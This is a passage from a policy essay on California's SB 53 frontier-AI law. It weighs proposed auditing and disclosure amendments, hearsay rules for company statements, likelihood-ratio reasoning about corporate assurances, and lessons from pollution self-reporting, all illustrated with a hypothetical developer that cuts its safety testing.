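| Monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation | OpenAI, August | Little: companies would have to pay for monitoring but not report its cost |
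| Stronger cybersecurity throughout development | OpenAI, August | Little, for the same reason |
| Licensed auditors during training, development and deployment | California, November | Test plans, staffing and schedules, if auditors may ask for them |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | California, November | Cuts that these people witnessed, if they involve a danger or violation |
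| Disclosure of computing power used to automate AI development | California, November | Spending on part of development, but not on safety |
| More incident reports, with critical ones due within 48 hours | California, November | Little, unless the reports include staffing |
| State investigation after an emergency shutdown | California, November | Possibly staffing and decisions before the emergency |

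Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed substantial engineering work and "meaningful compute". OpenAI was describing a safety resource trade-off, but it gave no figures for the money, staff, computing power or time involved. Its proposed amendment could make other companies commit similar resources to safety without requiring any of them to disclose the amounts.

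The licensed auditors proposed in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* could reveal the most. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report, which Governor Newsom presented on 18 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by Anadolu Agency, the auditors would turn state standards into test procedures and assess models throughout development. Developers would have to give them sufficient access, and regulators would receive the auditors' unredacted findings.

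An auditor present at Alder from the start could see the eight-week plan before anyone had a reason to hide it, then notice when testing stopped. One who arrived after the launch might see only a completed three-week programme. The standards would still need to make time and staffing part of the audit, because an auditor whose only task was to run a fixed set of tests might never ask how many people Alder had assigned to its own tests.

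California might also choose each company's auditor, so that Alder couldn't reward a lenient one with more work. The report recommends that officials consider this arrangement and that the state be able to revoke the licence of an auditor who lacks independence or expertise.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom's September order sought recommendations on requiring outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of their safety frameworks. An evaluator who worked inside Alder and attended its planning meetings could hear the argument over the launch date as it happened. She would be much less useful if Alder gave her access only to the model.

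Extending whistleblower protection to former employees would make it safer for them to take documents or recollections to the state. This matters because people often speak about a company's decision after leaving, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI in 2024. The extension wouldn't necessarily protect them if they went to the press, and a complaint about staffing might still have to involve a danger or a violation.

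The November recommendations are not binding unless the Legislature turns them into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign or veto any bill.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues take a more gradual approach in the Carnegie Endowment's report of 10 November. In the summary, they call for California to improve incident reporting, strengthen its system for evaluating AI, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They don't propose there that companies disclose safety budgets or staff.

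They do identify the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks as an important choice for the state. More detail could matter a great deal here because Alder must obey its framework. If California required a framework to specify a minimum test period or explain how the company sets one, a later cut to that period would be easier to detect. SB 53 gives no agency an express power to demand that detail, so the state would probably need to amend the law.

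### The case for light disclosure

The California Assembly's privacy committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", and there are good arguments for starting that way. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may allow serious harm if they wait for certainty. SB 53 lets companies try different methods while the state collects evidence about which ones reduce risk.

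That is a strong argument against making every company test every model for eight weeks, but a weaker one against making companies publish how long they tested, because those figures would help the state learn whether longer tests find more problems. A publication rule would set no minimum, so a company could report three weeks and still comply.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavier rules could protect established developers from new competitors, who would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring technology. He also thought such protections might be necessary. The concern is more serious for start-ups than for the large developers that now have to publish frameworks.

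Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that SB 53 is a good first step but complains about the lack of verification. It cites the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which inspired SB 53's approach but also warned that transparency alone is insufficient. The report used the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the evidence.

Verification alone would not be enough. As ARI points out, SB 53 allows a company to write in its framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. An auditor could then confirm that the company had followed its framework. The law also doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds. An auditor would need a standard for what a safety team should be able to do in order to object that the team was too small.

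ARI made these criticisms in arguing against SB 53 as a model for federal law. It worried, among other things, that Congress might take years to correct a weak standard, whereas California's Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can change course faster. Newsom's spokesperson similarly told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The light version is easier to defend as a start if the state does update it, and the events of 2026 have given legislators plenty of evidence to use in updating it.

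## How much weight do statements in the filings deserve?

Unless an auditor or investigator sees Alder's records, readers have to decide how far to believe what Alder publishes. When courts face this problem, a judge first decides whether a statement is admissible, meaning that the court may consider it as evidence. The judge or jury then decides how much weight it deserves, which may be almost none.

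### Who can use a company's words in court

Courts are wary of hearsay, which is a statement made outside the hearing and offered as proof of what it asserts. In a case about a suspended driving licence, the Supreme Court of California noted that nobody disputed that an accident report was hearsay. A statement in an official report can therefore still be hearsay. The drafters' notes in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as factors in judging a witness. Lawyers can question a witness about all three, which they can't do with a system card.

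Statements in a filing deserve different weight when an opponent uses them against the company that made them. Under *Section 1220* of the California Evidence Code (2024), the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a statement offered against the person or company that made it, if that person or company is a party to the case. Federal courts reach the same result under *Rule 801* of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

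Suppose the state sues Alder for skipping tests that its framework promised. The state can use Alder's statement "We tested this model for three weeks" to prove that testing lasted three weeks. Alder has little ground to complain that it couldn't cross-examine the speaker, since the statement is its own. But if Alder offers "Our testing was rigorous" to prove that its testing was rigorous, the state can object that this is hearsay, because section 1220 covers only statements offered against the party that made them. Alder would then have to call its head of testing, whom the state could question, or rely on another exception, such as the one for routine business records.

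A statement in Alder's filings can count against the company later, even if it was a boast and admitted nothing. In 2011 the committee responsible for the federal rules of evidence replaced "admissions" with "statements" in the title of the rule on such statements, because the old word wrongly suggested that a company must have admitted something. *Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*, a chapter of a legal treatise, quotes the committee's explanation that the statement need not have been against the company's interest when it was made.

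Who made the statement matters more. A release report on Alder's website is plainly Alder's own statement, but an employee's message may not be. In federal court, what employees write about their work while they hold the job can be used against their employer. California's code instead covers statements by people the company authorised to speak for it on the subject. A tester's message complaining about the five lost weeks might therefore be admissible against Alder in federal court but need another exception in state court. *Confessions And Admissions* (2007), the article of the code that contains California's rule, also lets an opponent use statements that a party has adopted as its own. If Alder published an outside evaluator's complaint about lack of time and wrote that it agreed, the state could treat the complaint as Alder's, but publishing it without agreeing might not be enough.

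Hearsay would be less of an obstacle in a case under SB 53's ban on false statements, because the state would offer Alder's sentence to show that Alder published it, not that it was true. The state would use other evidence to prove the sentence false. Alder could likewise offer the rest of its report to show what else it had told readers.

Journalists and researchers don't have to follow these rules, but the reason for them also applies outside court. When Alder praises its own testing, nobody has questioned the people who did the testing.

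### How to measure weight

The weight a statement deserves depends on how much more likely a developer would be to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the developer would be equally likely to make the statement either way, so it provides no evidence about the claim, even if it sounds sincere.

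Suppose 200 companies each release a model, and 100 of them tested it properly. Of those, 90 publish a reassuring statement about their tests, as do 60 of the other 100. So 150 companies publish such a statement, and 90 of them tested properly. A reader who sees one should raise her estimate that the company tested properly from 50% to 60%.

Now suppose the ban deters some companies in the second group, so that only 40 of them publish the reassurance. With the 90 from the first group, that makes 130 companies, so a reader who sees the reassurance should raise her belief that the company is in the first group to 69%. The table also covers companies that make an admission or say nothing. All the figures are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

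| Statement | Claim | Chance of the statement if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance without the ban | The company tested properly | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Reassurance with the ban | The company tested properly | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 69% |
| Admission of a cut | The company cut its tests | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |
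| Silence about test length | The company cut its tests | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |

A company's admission that it cut its tests is strong evidence that it did, because a company that hadn't cut them would have little reason to say it had. This is true even though most companies that cut their tests would never admit it. The 2% allows for mistakes by companies that hadn't cut their tests, such as an employee misreading the schedule.

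Silence is not evidence here because it is equally likely either way. The same is roughly true of facts that hardly any company publishes, such as the number of testers. But silence can be evidence when readers would expect a statement. In the example with the ban, 10 of the companies that tested properly give no reassurance, compared with 60 of those that didn't. A reader who finds no reassurance should therefore lower her belief that the company tested properly from 50% to 14%. Without the ban, she should lower it to 20%. If the ban does discourage false reassurance, it also makes missing reassurance stronger evidence that a company didn't test properly.

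The reader's initial view also matters. A reader who already had good reason to doubt Alder, and put the chance of proper testing at 20%, should raise it only to 36% after reading the reassurance with the ban in force, so she would still think Alder probably hadn't tested properly.

A company adds little evidence by repeating an assurance. If Alder gives the same assurance in its framework, its release report and a blog post, the same managers probably approved all three versions. If the first is wrong, the other two are likely to be wrong for the same reason, so the reader should stay close to 69%. Counting the assurance three times, as if the statements were independent, would wrongly raise the estimate to 92%.

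### What a false statement would cost

The fall from 60% to 40% is only an illustration. The actual deterrent effect of the ban depends on how much a company could lose by making false statements and how likely that loss is.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation looks tiny beside the revenue of the largest companies. In May 2026 Anthropic put its revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year, which is $1 million about every 11 minutes. A company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold would take in $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours. These comparisons understate the burden somewhat, because companies pay penalties out of what is left after costs. But a company may not expect to be caught. If one false statement in ten led to the full penalty, the average penalty would be $100,000 per false statement.

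But revenue is a poor measure of the temptation to lie, because Alder gains from launching five weeks early whether or not it lies about its tests. It can lawfully omit how long the tests lasted, or call them "appropriate". Lying is worthwhile only if it brings Alder more than those options would, and often the extra gain would be very small. A modest penalty might therefore stop Alder from falsely claiming eight weeks of tests, even though it would never stop Alder from cutting the tests short.

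Alder would be more tempted to lie when leaving out the length of its testing would look bad. A large customer may insist on knowing how long Alder tested, Alder may have published that figure for its last five models, or its framework may have promised eight weeks. In those cases a lie could save a contract or avoid an investigation, so the $1 million penalty is less of a deterrent.

A company caught lying also faces consequences beyond SB 53's penalties. Customers who bought the model because of its safety record might leave. Investors who relied on the statement could sue, and the federal rule at issue in *Macquarie* applies to private share sales as well as to listed companies. If the model later injured someone, the victim's lawyers could show jurors the false statement, and they might then doubt everything else the company said. For a large developer, these consequences probably matter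 more than the civil penalty, though they also depend on somebody discovering the lie.

A false statement is more likely to be caught when many people know the truth. If Alder claimed 200 testers and had 40, its employees could see that the figure was wrong, and any of them might tell an investigator. Only a few managers would know whether a claim such as "We chose the launch date after careful consideration of safety" was true, and they would have little reason to contradict it. The ban therefore probably deters a false headcount better than a false account of the company's motives.

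### What pollution reports suggest

Pollution reporting is one way to check how accurately companies describe themselves when the law requires them to, because scientists can measure the air independently. The US Toxics Release Inventory requires plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Like SB 53, it relies on companies' own accounts to inform the public.

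In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), De Marchi and Hamilton compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the plants' reported emissions and the monitor readings. In many collections of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Invented or badly estimated numbers often depart from it. When low first digits were the most common in a chemical's monitor readings, De Marchi and Hamilton expected the same in the plants' reports. They didn't find this for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, and concluded that plants were not reporting their emissions of them accurately.

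Both comparisons are imperfect, because a monitor also picks up pollution from other sources and an unusual pattern of first digits can't show whether a plant reported too little or too much.

Later researchers have interpreted the study differently. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, cite it as evidence that plants underreported lead and nitric acid. Clay, Severnini and Wang (2025), in *The Hidden Toll of Airborne Lead*, cite it among analyses that found the inventory generally accurate. Their interpretation seems generous, especially since their own paper is about lead. But they also found that reported leaks of lead, combined with wind speed, were strongly linked to readings on EPA monitors. Both findings can be right, because if a plant always reports half of what it releases, its figures are too low but still rise and fall with its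 actual releases.

The other evidence is mixed too. Currie and Schmieder describe an audit by Natan and Miller of plants that had reported large changes in the early years. Real changes in operations and production explained over 90% of the reductions. They also cite a study by Koehler and Spengler that found systematic underreporting in the aluminium industry.

A more recent study provides only weak evidence that facilities report their releases accurately. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that total releases from 7,684 facilities followed the expected pattern of digits, and interpreted this as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread. But the first digits would still follow Benford's law if every plant reported exactly half its releases.

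Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that companies reported lead emissions significantly more accurately after the EPA changed its lead rules in 2001, although the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. They suggest that the rule's specific requirements led companies to invest in better reporting, and that growing public awareness of lead's dangers may have helped. If they are right, California might get more accurate filings by specifying how to count testers and test days than by raising the penalty alone.

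Public attention seems to have affected how water systems reported lead levels as well. UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis* describes a study of levels reported by US water systems from 2011 to 2020. Systems above certain levels had to test more often or take expensive corrective steps. Before 2016, about 3% of medium-sized systems reported a level exactly at a federal threshold, which the researchers considered unlikely to happen by chance. After the contamination of Flint's water became a national scandal, such reports almost disappeared. The researchers don't allege deliberate fraud.

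AI companies face a similar temptation when a test result is near a threshold that would trigger costly safeguards. A result just below the threshold deserves a closer look, but one company releases too few models for a statistical test like this.

A company can report inaccurate figures without intending to mislead. In *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels*, ProPublica compiled results from 20 industrial plants that the EPA had required to install temporary air monitors. In 36 of 37 comparisons, the monitors measured more pollution than the EPA had predicted from the plants' own estimates. At a steel industry plant near Pittsburgh, benzene levels were 37 times higher than predicted. Some of the difference could come from the computer model the EPA used to predict concentrations from emissions. Cary Secrest, who inspected plants for the EPA for 20 years, doubted that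 companies were deliberately reporting too little. He thought it was impossible to know the emissions of such plants without measuring them.

Most plants calculate their emissions rather than measure them. Clay and colleagues found that plants used monitoring for 22% of their figures for lead from chimneys and vents, and 9% of their figures for lead that escaped in other ways.

The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. Alder can count the weeks it tested on a calendar instead of estimating them with a formula, so a wrong figure would be harder to excuse. But outsiders have no equivalent of an air monitor to check that figure. The closest thing is an evaluator's own account of how long it had with a model, such as METR's figures for its work with OpenAI.

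The EPA also has far more ways to check the reports it receives. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, its staff look for plants that report sudden large changes, repeat the same quantities for more than two years, or give different figures to other EPA programmes. They can do this because thousands of plants report quantities every year, whereas SB 53 produces mostly prose from a handful of companies. The EPA also carried out over 3,200 inspections and issued 683 fines for failing to report in the first five years, according to Currie and Schmieder. They put the maximum fine at $27,500 per violation per day, which could in theory exceed $10 million over a year.

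The pollution studies therefore don't show what share of AI companies' statements are false. They suggest that a legal duty to report can produce useful figures, that errors can persist when accurate reporting is expensive, and that accuracy improves when the rules are specific and people are paying attention. Statements in SB 53 filings mostly lack those advantages, except for specific figures that outsiders can confirm.

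### Which statements deserve the most weight

This ranking runs from the strongest kind of statement to the weakest.

| Rank | Kind of statement | Example | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specific, checkable fact | Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra | Someone outside OpenAI can contradict it |
| 2 | Admission | Anthropic's push on security overlooked evaluations | Anthropic had little to gain by inventing it |
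| 3 | Claim of compliance | OpenAI was confident that it had complied with SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex | The ban covers it, but its meaning depends on the framework |
| 4 | General assurance | OpenAI's security programme allocates resources "effectively" | A company could write it whatever its budget |
| 5 | Omission | OpenAI's report on Astra gives no number of testers | Most companies leave this out |

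Checkable facts deserve the most weight because a company that invents one takes a large risk. Suppose 40 of 100 companies that tested for eight weeks would publish that figure, but only 1 of 100 that tested for less would claim it. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a company tested for eight weeks should raise that to about 98% after seeing the figure. The figure is much weaker evidence that the tests were good, since a company can spend eight weeks on easy tests. A figure that only the company can see, such as the computing power it used, deserves less weight than one that an evaluator can confirm.

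An admission can deserve more weight than a checkable fact if it is specific and damages the company. But some statements that look like admissions help the company. When OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, it was also presenting itself as willing to make sacrifices for safety. A developer that calls its model dangerous may impress customers with the model's capabilities. The 94% in the earlier example applies only when the company would rather not have made the statement.

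Claims of compliance vary most in how much weight they deserve, because they are only as exact as the commitments they refer to. "We complied with our framework" deserves almost as much weight as a checkable fact if the framework requires eight weeks of testing, but little more than a general assurance if it requires "appropriate" testing.

General assurances deserve some weight if the company has explained what it means by them. Meta's promise of "sufficient" resources would be more informative if Meta published its Director of Alignment and Risk's view on whether they were enough.

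Omissions usually deserve the least weight, but an omission that breaks with a developer's past practice can deserve more. If Alder had published the length of its tests for five models in a row and then stopped, the omission might be stronger evidence that it had cut testing than any assurance in the same report would be that it had not.
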